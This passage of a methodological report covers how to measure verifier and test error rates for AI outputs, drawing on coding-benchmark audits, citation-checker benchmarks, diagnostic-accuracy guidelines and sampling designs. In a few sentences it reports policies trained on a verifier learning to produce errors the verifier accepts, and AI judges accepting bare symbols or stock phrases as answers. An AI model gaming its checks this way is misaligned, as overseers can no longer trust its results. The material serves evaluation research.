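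*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a similar collection used for training. The audit counted a passing patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour the developers' fix left unchanged. This rule misses patches that only partly fix the problem.

| Audit | Passing patches | Method | Share found wrong |
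|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | All the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Comparison with the developers' fix, plus inspection of a sample | About 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | New AI-written tests | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 from one small model | Two AI judges and a script that exposes the error | 26.1%, with another 37.3% undetermined |

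The share of patches rejected depends heavily on how thorough the audit is. UTBoost, an earlier project by some of the *SWE-ABS* researchers, also added AI-written tests, but these rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%.

New tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the developers' own solution. One required the output to be at most 42 characters long, only because the developers had chosen that limit. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before counting. Leaving out the 53 tasks would lower the share found wrong to about 15%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of good patches that the tests wrongly reject.

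Zhang and colleagues' verdicts are also uncertain. Two of the researchers each judged 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without seeing the verdicts. One called 10 of them wrong, and the other called 12 wrong.

New bugs often have no developer tests, so agents write their own. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which, among patches that passed AI-written tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using the AI-written tests, these shares rose to 25.5% and 36%. For each model, revision increased the number of patches that passed the AI-written tests by 22, and the number that passed those tests but failed the hidden ones by 13 or 14.

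### Patches that work but would be refused

Maintainers can reject a patch that fixes the bug because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could reject a patch for not solving the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality.

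The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for their strictness, because they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR, which studies the abilities of AI models, notes that a human developer could normally revise a patch after a review, but the models had only one attempt.

This half can't be compared directly with the 11% or 20% in the other audits, because it includes patches refused for code quality, which aren't false acceptances for a team that only needs working code. The mix of reasons for refusal also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality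 problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly wrote better code.

### Whether the wrong share falls as models improve

Yu and colleagues published scores for 29 models, all using the same simple agent software. These scores imply that the share of passing patches that the new tests reject ranges from 21% to 35% across models and falls only slightly as models improve. It averages 27.5% for the nine models that passed fewer than 35% of tasks and 23% for the six that passed more than 67%.

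Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym tasks and later applied new tests to its passing patches. On the tasks that had new tests, the share of passing patches they rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training.

METR found weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was widening by about 10 percentage points a year. The estimate falls to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when only the leading model at each time is included.

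The share of passing patches that are wrong has probably fallen a great deal over a longer period. Wu and colleagues cite a set of 1,988 passing patches from PraPR, an older automatic repair program, and 1,905 of them (96%) were wrong. The programs and tests were different, though, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Residual error and false acceptance in audit data

All these shares are residual error rates, because the auditors started with accepted patches. Calculating the false-acceptance rate also requires the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected.

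Yu and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of both, if every patch that failed the original tests counts as wrong.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed new tests as well | Residual error rate | Implied false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% | 32% |
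| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |

On 500 tasks, Llama 4 Scout wrote 472 wrong patches, and the original tests accepted 12 of them. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 210 wrong patches, and the tests accepted 82. Going by the residual error rate alone, the tests seem to have worked slightly better for the stronger model, but they accepted a far larger share of its wrong patches. One would expect this if weak models mostly write patches that any test would catch.

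The estimate depends on the new tests being right. Suppose they wrongly rejected 20% of good patches from every model. The apparent residual error rate would be 20% for all of them, and the implied false-acceptance rate would rise with the pass rate even if no wrong patch had passed. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Yu and colleagues inspected 100 rejected patches and assigned a fault to each, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35).

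Some patches that failed the original tests may have been correct, which would make the actual false-acceptance rate higher. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers' tests can be too strict because they check one particular change. If half of Claude 4.5 Opus's 128 failing patches were correct, its implied false-acceptance rate would be 56% instead of 39%.

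How often tests reject correct fixes seems to vary between collections. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But in SWE-Gym, which people hadn't screened in the same way, Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. One task asks for a warning without specifying the wording, but its hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence.

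METR's check of rejected patches is unusual. Wang and colleagues, for example, re-examined the 877 patches that passed but not the 623 attempts that didn't. They found that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which implies a false-acceptance rate of about 13% if all 623 rejected attempts were wrong, and a higher one if some were correct. Two-phase labelling, in which people also grade a sample of the rejected items, would replace that assumption with an estimate.

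### Citation checkers and false alarms

Conferences have begun to screen submitted papers for references that an AI model invented. *HALLMARK* reports that an audit of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found 53 with fabricated citations, so at least 1.1% of accepted papers had them. This audit has the same limitation as the software audits. It covered only accepted papers, so it can't show how many papers with fabricated citations the reviewers had caught.

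*HALLMARK* is a benchmark rather than an audit. It contains 2,526 references, 1,036 of them genuine. The researchers made most of the others by altering genuine references, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word or two in the title. Because the set includes both genuine and false references, it measures each checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate.

On the main test set, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% and wrongly flagged 5%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 71.3%. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 references, of which 2% are fabricated.

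| Checker | Fabricated, flagged (of 200) | Genuine, flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 181 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 4,028 | 4.0% |

By Bayes' rule, the false-alarm rate affects the number of flags much more than the detection rate does. One more percentage point of false alarms adds 98 flags, while one more point of detection adds two. A paper with 40 genuine references would get about 16 false flags from GPT-5.1 and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each flag is in effect an accusation against the paper's authors, so a person has to check it.

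A low false-alarm rate doesn't by itself make a checker's flags reliable. A program that only looks up each reference's digital identifier has the lowest false-alarm rate in the comparison, 4.3%, but it catches 22% of fabrications, so only 9.4% of its flags would be right.

The 2% figure is an assumption and may be too high. The NeurIPS audit counted papers with at least one fabricated reference, and the share of references that are fabricated would be much smaller. If 0.5% of references were fabricated, about 1% of GPT-5.1's flags and 3% of Claude Opus 4.7's would be correct.

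Letting a model search databases can make false alarms more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 43% when it could use lookup tools. Models with these tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database lacks some genuine papers. In a separate test using three databases and a fixed rule, flagging any reference missing from at least one database produced a false-alarm rate of 73%. Flagging only references missing from all three cut that rate to 5%, but also cut the detection rate from 84% to 25%.

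### References newer than the checker

Most of the genuine references in the main test set are to papers from 2021 to 2023. The researchers also tested the models on 300 genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than the models' training data. On these, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. If 2% of references were fabricated and GPT-5.1 still caught 84% of them, only about 2% of the references it flagged would be fabricated.

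This is a change in case mix among the correct items. The new references are as genuine as the old ones, but they are less likely to be in the model's training data, and the model tends to flag papers it wasn't trained on as invented. A test set of older papers would therefore underestimate the false alarms at a conference, where authors cite a lot of recent work.

Eight of the 12 models tested without lookup tools had false-alarm rates of about 60% to 89% on the newer papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near their earlier rates, at 12% and 7%. Their training data was among the most recent, so they may have seen the papers. However, a test of whether Opus could name the authors from the titles suggested that memory wasn't the main reason.

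A checker's error rates can also change while the references stay the same. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the main test set rose from 7% to 15%, although the researchers requested the model by the same name through the same kind of online service. A conference that relied on the May figure in September would have got about twice as many false flags as it expected.

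## What STARD and QUADAS would ask of a verifier study

Anyone using a published verifier score has to find out whose answers the verifier checked, how the researchers chose those answers, and whether the score applies to a different policy. Doctors have the same difficulty with studies of diagnostic tests, and medical researchers have developed two aids since 2003. STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist of what authors should report. QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is a set of questions for judging whether a study's results are trustworthy and apply to the patients a reader has in mind.

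STARD, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, first appeared in 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) revised it into a list of 30 items in *STARD 2015*. They explain that sensitivity and specificity depend on how patients present and which tests they have already had, and that many authors don't fully report this. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use AI to diagnose patients, and it encourages authors to describe their datasets and how they evaluated the AI.

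The original QUADAS, also from 2003, has 14 questions. According to the University of Bristol, the first is whether the patients in the study were representative of those who will receive the test in practice. QUADAS-2 followed in 2011 and QUADAS-3 in February 2026. Both rate a study's risk of bias separately from its applicability.

A study is biased if flaws in its design or conduct make its results wrong even for the question it set out to answer. Its results are applicable if the patients, the test and the definition of the disease match the reader's own question. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rapid antigen test. A well-run study in children may have a low risk of bias but might not show how the test performs in adults.

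### Reporting the mix of answers

The table pairs the STARD items that matter most for case mix with a possible counterpart in a verifier study.

| STARD 2015 item | Counterpart for a verifier |
|---|---|
| Intended use and role of the test | Which policy the verifier will check, and whether it will filter answers or reward them in training |
| How, where and when the researchers identified participants | Which policy wrote the answers, to which questions and when |
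| Whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | How the researchers chose answers from everything the policy wrote |
| Cut-offs, and whether the researchers set them in advance | The score at which the verifier rejects an answer, and when the researchers chose it |
| Severity of disease in people who have it | How obvious or subtle the wrong answers are |
| Alternative diagnoses in people without the disease | Features that make correct answers look wrong, such as unusual notation |

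Severity is the hardest of these to report for a verifier. Doctors use standard stages for many cancers, but researchers have no standard scale for how subtle an error is. They could instead report how many of the wrong answers contain a self-contradiction or a basic arithmetic mistake, as Zhou and colleagues did, or what share of the wrong answers a fixed set of other verifiers misses. Either figure would help readers compare a benchmark's errors with those of a new policy.

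The item on alternative diagnoses would greatly change reports about citation checkers. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged a far larger share of genuine references to recent papers than of those to older ones. A study that described its correct items only as "genuine references" would hide this difference.

STARD covers cut-offs because a cut-off chosen after seeing the results can make a test look too good. In a small study, the cut-off with the best results did well partly by luck, so it will probably do worse on new patients. Reitsma and colleagues mention researchers who choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Collot and colleagues recommend the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the same one. A team that follows their advice should therefore measure the verifier's error rates on a new set of answers, especially if the first set had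 fewer than 100 wrong answers or fewer than 100 correct ones.

### How QUADAS-2 treats a balanced set

STARD only asks authors to describe these choices. QUADAS-2 helps reviewers judge whether the choices could have distorted the results. It has three questions about the selection of patients:

1. Did the study enrol a consecutive or random sample?
2. Did it avoid a case-control design?
3. Did it avoid inappropriate exclusions?

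A balanced verifier benchmark usually fails the second question, because its builders choose wrong and correct answers separately. But a "no" is only a reason for reviewers to look more closely. Reitsma and colleagues explain that the estimates are biased if the people with or without the disease differ from those in the target population. If researchers draw both groups at random from one consecutive series of patients, the estimates aren't biased, and reviewers can rate the risk of bias as low as long as they give the reason.

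This exception would cover a team that balances one policy's answers by discarding correct ones at random, but not a team that plants errors in correct answers, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the policy's own.

The question about exclusions can reveal bias in either direction. The tool's background document, *QUADAS-2* (2022), describes a review of a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis in which studies of patients with confirmed diagnoses found a higher sensitivity than studies that included people whose disease was only suspected. *ProcessBench* may have a similar bias, because its builders discarded solutions on which experts couldn't agree. Excluding patients whose disease is easy to recognise can instead make a test look worse than it is. The harder companion set to Yan and colleagues' *VerifyBench* could have this effect, because it contains only answers on which leading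 models disagreed.

Another QUADAS question is whether every patient had the same reference standard. In a study of a blood test for clots in the lungs, patients who tested positive had a scan, while those who tested negative had only a follow-up. If the follow-up missed any clots, the study would have counted those patients as correctly cleared, making the test look too accurate. Audits of coding benchmarks that re-examine only the patches that passed, as Wang and colleagues' did, have a similar weakness, because they can't find correct patches that failed.

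The original QUADAS also asks whether the reference standard was independent of the test. DeepSeek's automated proof labels would not be independent if a team used them to evaluate the verifier that helped produce them.

Reviewers can use the QUADAS-C extension to judge comparisons between two tests. They check whether every patient had both tests or was randomly assigned to one. A team can easily run two verifiers on the same answers. But if each verifier is used to train its own policy, the policies soon produce different answers, and it is no longer fair to compare the verifiers' error rates on those answers. The same applies to the two verifiers in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs.

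### What QUADAS-3 changed

Before looking at any study, reviewers who use QUADAS-3 describe the ideal trial for their question. They then compare each real study with it. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) lists describing an ideal trial among the main changes from QUADAS-2.

Reviewers also judge each estimate separately, whereas QUADAS-2 users gave one set of ratings to a whole study. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers define their questions and ideal trials once per review. For each study, they draw a diagram of how participants moved through it and choose which accuracy estimates to assess. They then rate the risk of bias and the applicability of each estimate and make an overall judgement.

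QUADAS-3 has four domains: participants, index test (the test under evaluation), target condition and analysis. The new analysis domain replaces one called "flow and timing". Reviewers rate the risk of bias in all four and applicability in the first three.

The developers tested the tool with researchers in four stages, including a workshop with 16 people and trials in five systematic reviews. *Piloting QUADAS-3* reports generally positive feedback, including on the ideal trial and the separate judgements for each estimate. This suggests that reviewers find the tool usable, but it isn't evidence that different reviewers would reach the same ratings.

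### Appraising a balanced benchmark

Suppose a tutoring company uses Qwen3-32B to answer math questions and wants Qwen2.5-72B to screen the answers. The questions resemble those in Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks, the verifier has no answer key, and students rely only on the final result. The company wants to know what share of wrong answers the verifier will catch.

In the ideal trial, the company would take a random sample of the answers Qwen3-32B gives to students, before anyone knows which are wrong. Qwen2.5-72B would check each answer with the prompt and settings the company plans to use. Mathematicians who hadn't seen its verdicts would decide whether each final result was right. The analysis would include every answer in the sample, even those on which the verifier gave no clear verdict.

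In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this verifier caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. The table gives one possible set of ratings.

| Domain | 68% estimate: risk of bias | 68% estimate: concern about applicability | 17% estimate: risk of bias | 17% estimate: concern about applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Index test | Low | Low | Low | Low |
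| Target condition | Low | Low | Unclear | Low |
| Analysis | Low | Not rated | Low | Not rated |
| Overall | Low | High | Unclear | Low |

In the participants domain, the researchers departed from a random sample in two ways. They used only problems that all 15 models had failed at least once, and they gave each problem equal weight however often a model failed it. The risk of bias is probably still low, because the detection rates of most verifiers, including this one, didn't depend consistently on a problem's difficulty. A stricter reviewer could rate it high, since the mistakes a model makes repeatedly may differ from those it makes only once.

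The 17% estimate is much more applicable because it comes from the company's own policy. The other estimate comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model whose errors more often include contradictions and basic mistakes, so they are a poor substitute for the errors that the company's students would see.

The index test raises few concerns. The verifier gave a verdict directly, so there was no cut-off to choose after seeing the results, and it had no access to the answer key. The applicability rating depends on the company using a similar prompt and checking each answer in a new conversation. If the company checked answers in long batches, earlier verdicts might change how strict the verifier is.

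In the target condition domain, the study counts an answer as an error only if its final result is wrong. This suits the company, which uses only the final result. For a company that published full derivations, there would be a serious concern about applicability, because correct results can rest on faulty steps. The risk of bias comes from mistakes in the answer keys. These affect the 17% estimate more, because a strong model is more likely than a weak one to be right when the key is wrong. The experiment doesn't establish how many keys were wrong.

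The analysis domain is straightforward because the researchers applied the same reference standard to every answer, and the verifier's verdict didn't affect which answers they graded.

The 68% estimate therefore has a lower risk of bias than the 17% one but is much less useful to the company. Checking another 10,000 of Llama's errors would make the 68% estimate more precise but no more relevant.

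If the company replaced Qwen3-32B with a leading model of late 2026, both estimates would raise a high concern about applicability, because the company would be asking a different question even though the experiment had not changed.

The false-alarm rate needs its own appraisal because the sampling affects it differently. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in 60 of 64 attempts and a hard one right in four of 64. A balanced set would contain four correct answers to each, so the hard problem would supply half of the correct answers in the set but only 6% of those in the model's full output. If the verifier rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easy problem and 49% of those to the hard one, its false-alarm rate would be 25% on the balanced set but 3.6% on the full output. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, verifiers accepted nearly all the correct answers from the strongest models,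 so balancing can't have overstated the false-alarm rate by much for those models, though the overstatement could be larger for weaker ones.

### A rating doesn't correct the estimate

After this appraisal, the company knows that it shouldn't rely on the 68% estimate, but it can't work out the right figure from the ratings. Reitsma and colleagues note that reviewers often can't predict the size of a bias. Reviewers also can't add up the ratings, because the background document for *QUADAS-2* rules out a summary quality score. They can leave out weak studies, or check whether their results differ from those of strong ones. These approaches work when there are many studies of the same test, but few verifiers have more than one or two.

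STARD depends on authors to follow it, and it has improved reporting only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported 1.4 more items on average after the 2003 version appeared. Two later evaluations compared studies from 2015 with studies from 2019. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting...?* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) examined *European Radiology*, which began encouraging authors to use STARD in 2017. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory...?* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) examined *Radiology*, which made checklists such as STARD compulsory in 2016.

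| Share of studies reporting the item, 2015 → 2019 | *European Radiology* (encouraged) | *Radiology* (compulsory) |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers sampled participants | 45% → 54% | 56% → 93% |
| Severity in people with the disease | 93% → 86% | 90% → 85% |
| Alternative diagnoses in people without it | 76% → 67% | 59% → 74% |
| Table of test results against the reference standard | 10% → 19% | 5% → 11% |
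| Items reported, out of 29 | 15.1 → 16.3 (mean) | 18.0 → 19.5 (median) |

The compulsory checklist seems to have greatly increased how often authors described their sampling. But neither evaluation included a journal without a STARD policy, so some of the improvement could reflect a general trend. Even in *Radiology*, only three of the 27 studies from 2019 included the basic two-by-two table.

Better reporting also didn't lead to noticeably better designs. Case-control studies made up 13% of the *Radiology* sample in 2015 and 15% in 2019, and the share in *European Radiology* was similar in both years. If verifier benchmarks had to follow STARD, readers would learn how the builders chose the answers, but the builders might keep choosing them the same way.

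Neither tool was designed for something that adapts to the test. Unlike a tumour, a policy that trains on a verifier's verdicts can learn to produce the errors that the verifier accepts. QUADAS-2 includes a question about the interval between the test and the reference standard, in case the patient's condition changes. For a verifier used in training, the interval between the study and the use of its results matters more. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the false-acceptance rate rose so quickly that even an ideal study on the starting model would soon have been out of date. Reviewers could treat the error rates at each stage of training as separate estimates, each with its own rating for applicability.

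### A reporting protocol for verifiers

In 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol for studies that train policies with verifiers. Researchers would report the verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They would also report both the training reward and a trusted reward, so that readers can see whether the two diverge.

Like STARD, the protocol requires a precise description of the test, including the verifier's version and settings, which can greatly affect the results. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. If a study named only the software, readers might be unable to tell which of these configurations it had used.

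The protocol also includes adversarial tests, in which researchers try to trick the verifier. Even a perfect random sample of the policy's current answers might contain none of the tricks the policy will later learn. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave AI judges single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of answers. Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 15%. A team that measured only the false-acceptance rate on ordinary wrong answers would miss this weakness.

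STARD requires more detail about case mix than the protocol does. The protocol doesn't require researchers to report how they sampled the policy's answers, how subtle the errors were or whether they chose the cut-off in advance. A team could follow the protocol and still test the verifier only on answers that graders found easy to label.

The protocol also lets researchers report Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in place of the two error rates. J alone isn't enough for choosing a filter, because the strict and lenient verifiers compared earlier have the same J. STARD's two-by-two table would show how they differ, and readers could build that table themselves if researchers released the individual verdicts, as the protocol requests.

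## Sampling designs that measure the real false-acceptance rate

A team has to find a policy's errors before it can measure how many of them a verifier accepts. When errors are rare, finding them takes a lot of labelling, and many shortcuts distort the result. Medical researchers and survey statisticians have sampling designs that require less labelling and still give a sound estimate.

### Labelling every answer in the sample

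The simplest sound design is to take answers as the policy produces them, label them all, and count how many of the wrong ones the verifier accepted. Similarly, medical researchers usually enrol consecutive patients, meaning everyone who meets the entry criteria during a set period, so that they can't choose whom to include. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies without consecutive enrolment overstated accuracy by 50%.

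AI teams can often sample better than clinics can, because a truly random sample requires a complete list to draw from. Clinics rarely have such a list, but a policy's log is one. Sampling at random from a month of logs also avoids the risk of drawing most answers from a single customer, which can happen when the sample covers only one afternoon.

The cost depends on the policy error rate, e. If a is the expected false-acceptance rate and W is the acceptable margin either way, the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, given in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, is:

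answers to label = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) / (W² × e)

The table applies it to a false-acceptance rate of 40%.

| Policy error rate | Answers to label for ±10 points | Answers to label for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 920 | 3,700 |
| 2% | 4,600 | 18,400 |
| 1% | 9,200 | 36,900 |

If a policy gets 2% of its answers wrong, finding 100 errors requires labelling about 5,000 answers. Holtman, Berger and colleagues give a medical example in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*. About 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic stomach or bowel symptoms have inflammatory bowel disease, so a study of 6,146 children would include only 61 cases. If a test caught 49 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 90%.

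Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a much smaller sample because correct answers are plentiful. For a 2026 study of a respiratory test, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, the formula gives a sample size of 1,383 participants for measuring sensitivity and 82 for measuring specificity.

The count should include answers on which the verifier times out or gives no clear verdict. Pavlou and colleagues recommend reporting these separately and counting them against the test. When the verifier is used as a filter, a wrong answer is a false acceptance if the software passes it along because the verifier failed to respond.

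### When the sample contains no misses

A verifier that catches every error in a small sample may still have a substantial false-acceptance rate. If it catches all n errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05 for a, the false-acceptance rate. If the verifier catches all 30 errors in a sample, its false-acceptance rate could still be almost 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 errors without a miss. If the policy gets 2% of answers wrong, the team must label about 15,000 answers to find that many errors.

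The rule also applies to a spot check of accepted answers. Suppose a verifier has rejected 120 wrong answers and accepted 9,400 answers. A team labels 300 of the accepted answers and finds no errors. Up to 1% of the accepted answers could still be wrong. That would be 94 missed errors out of 214 wrong answers, a false-acceptance rate of 44%.

### Two-phase sampling

Obuchowski and Zhou (2002), in *Prospective studies of diagnostic test accuracy when disease prevalence is low*, consider two-phase sampling and stratification as ways to avoid enormous samples. Two-phase sampling gives everyone the cheap test and only some people the expensive reference standard. In one study that Holtman and colleagues list, parents and teachers filled in a questionnaire about children referred to mental health centres, and the reference standard for autism included a detailed interview.

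For a verifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the verifier on a large random sample of the policy's answers.
2. Label all the answers it rejects.
3. Label a random part of the answers it accepts.
4. Divide each count of errors by the share of that group that was labelled, then calculate the false-acceptance rate.

Suppose a team runs a verifier on 10,000 answers and labels a tenth of those it accepts.

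| | Answers | Labelled | Errors found | Answers each label represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 600 | 600 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Accepted | 9,400 | 940 | 8 | 10 | 80 |

The verifier missed an estimated 80 of 200 errors, a false-acceptance rate of 40%. The same labels give a policy error rate of 2%, a false-alarm rate of 4.9% and a residual error rate of 0.85%.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having found only eight errors among the labelled accepted answers. A count of eight is compatible with a long-run average from about 3.5 to 15.8, so the verifier could have missed between 35 and 158 errors. The false-acceptance rate is therefore between about 22% and 57%. If the team labelled twice as many accepted answers and found 16 errors, the interval would narrow to 28% to 52%.

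The team labelled 1,540 answers, far fewer than 5,000, but got a wider interval. A simple random sample of 1,540 answers would contain about 31 errors and give nearly the same margin. The two-phase design saves labels here mainly if someone already rechecks every rejected answer. The team then needs only 940 additional labels, and a simple random sample of 940 would have a margin of 22 points.

If the team only wants the false-acceptance rate, labelling a sample of the rejected answers is more efficient than labelling all of them. Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, worked out the best division of labels between positive and negative results. In this example, their approach would put about 240 labels on rejected answers and 1,300 on accepted ones, narrowing the margin by a little under two points. Compared with labelling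 the same fraction of both groups, the best division saves about half the labels when a test's sensitivity is 30% but almost none when it is above 80%, so it helps most with verifiers that miss most errors.

The verifier's verdicts can't replace many labels when errors are rare. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for combining an AI judge's ratings of every item with human ratings of a random subset. The number of human ratings this saves depends on R², the squared correlation between the two sets of ratings. With an R² of 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings. In the example above, R² between the verdicts and the truth is only 0.11, so even unlimited verdicts would save at most 11% of the labels needed to estimate the policy's error rate.

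### Partial verification bias

A team that forgot the weights would divide the eight missed errors by the 128 errors it found and report a false-acceptance rate of 6% instead of 40%. It would also report a false-alarm rate of 34% instead of 4.9%. This is partial verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. As *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains, their method assumes that, among cases with the same test result, disease is equally common in labelled and unlabelled cases. In the example, their method gives the same answer as multiplying by ten.

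Arifin and Yusof (2025) say in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* that the bias is still common in medical studies. Researchers can avoid it by planning for it. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a trial that screened 290 injured children. The researchers planned to follow up all 85 children marked as at risk but only the first 92 of the 205 marked as low risk, and they used Begg and Greenes's method to correct for the low-risk children they left out.

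The correction works only if, among answers with the same verdict, the choice of which to label is unrelated to whether they are wrong. If a team labelled 940 accepted answers because users had complained about them, it might find 100 errors, and multiplying by ten would wrongly give 1,000. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the labels establish from what random sampling adds. In the two-phase example, 8,460 accepted answers have no label. Without knowing how the team chose which answers to label, we could say only that the verifier missed between 8 and 8,468 errors, which puts its false-acceptance rate between 6% and 99%.

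Some teams label no accepted answers and wait for users to report mistakes. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) analyses a similar problem in breast cancer screening, where women with normal scans usually have no biopsy and researchers assume they are healthy. In its main example, an MRI scan detects 71% of the cancers that a mammogram missed. If only 10% of the cancers missed by both tests are ever found, the MRI scan appears to detect 96%. If users reported a tenth of the 80 errors in the two-phase example, the verifier's false-acceptance rate would appear to be 6%.

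Their example also shows why a verifier that only checks answers another verifier has accepted should be tested on those answers. The same MRI scan catches 86% of all cancers, but a smaller share of those the mammogram missed.

### Choosing which accepted answers to label

In the two-phase example, the team labels 117 correct accepted answers for every error it finds. It could find more errors by labelling more of the answers that look doubtful. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every answer has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the team weights each labelled answer by the inverse of that chance.

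The verifier's score is a natural way to group the accepted answers. Suppose 1,400 of the 9,400 accepted answers have scores near the cut-off and contain 60 of the 80 missed errors. The other 8,000 contain the remaining 20. The table shows the approximate margin of error for the false-acceptance rate when the team divides 940 labels between the two groups in different ways.

| Division of labels | Doubtful answers labelled | Confidently accepted answers labelled | Margin |
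|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 140 | 800 | ±16 points |
| More on doubtful answers | 390 | 550 | ±12 points |
| Most on doubtful answers | 700 | 240 | ±16 points |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups answers by an AI judge's confidence and includes proportional division of labels among the groups as one option. Moving some labels to the doubtful group narrows the margin of error by a quarter, but moving too many cancels that gain. If the team labelled 900 doubtful answers and only 40 confident ones, each of the 40 would represent 200 answers. About nine times in ten, the team would find no error among the 40 and estimate a false-acceptance rate of about 33%. In most of the remaining cases, it would find one error, which would count as 200 missed errors and raise the estimate to 68%.

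Pinterest, the image-sharing site, samples in this way every day to estimate the share of views going to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a post's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from another model. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's chance above zero. Using the score made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times more common in the sample.

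In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score, which concentrated the labels on the riskiest posts, made the interval almost three times as wide as weighting by the score. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%. An unreliable score therefore makes the estimate less precise but still valid. The same holds for a verifier with poorly calibrated confidence, because the estimate's validity comes from the random sampling within each group.

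A team that never labelled the answers the verifier accepted most confidently would lose this protection. The verifier would be most wrong about any errors among those answers, and no weighting could account for them.

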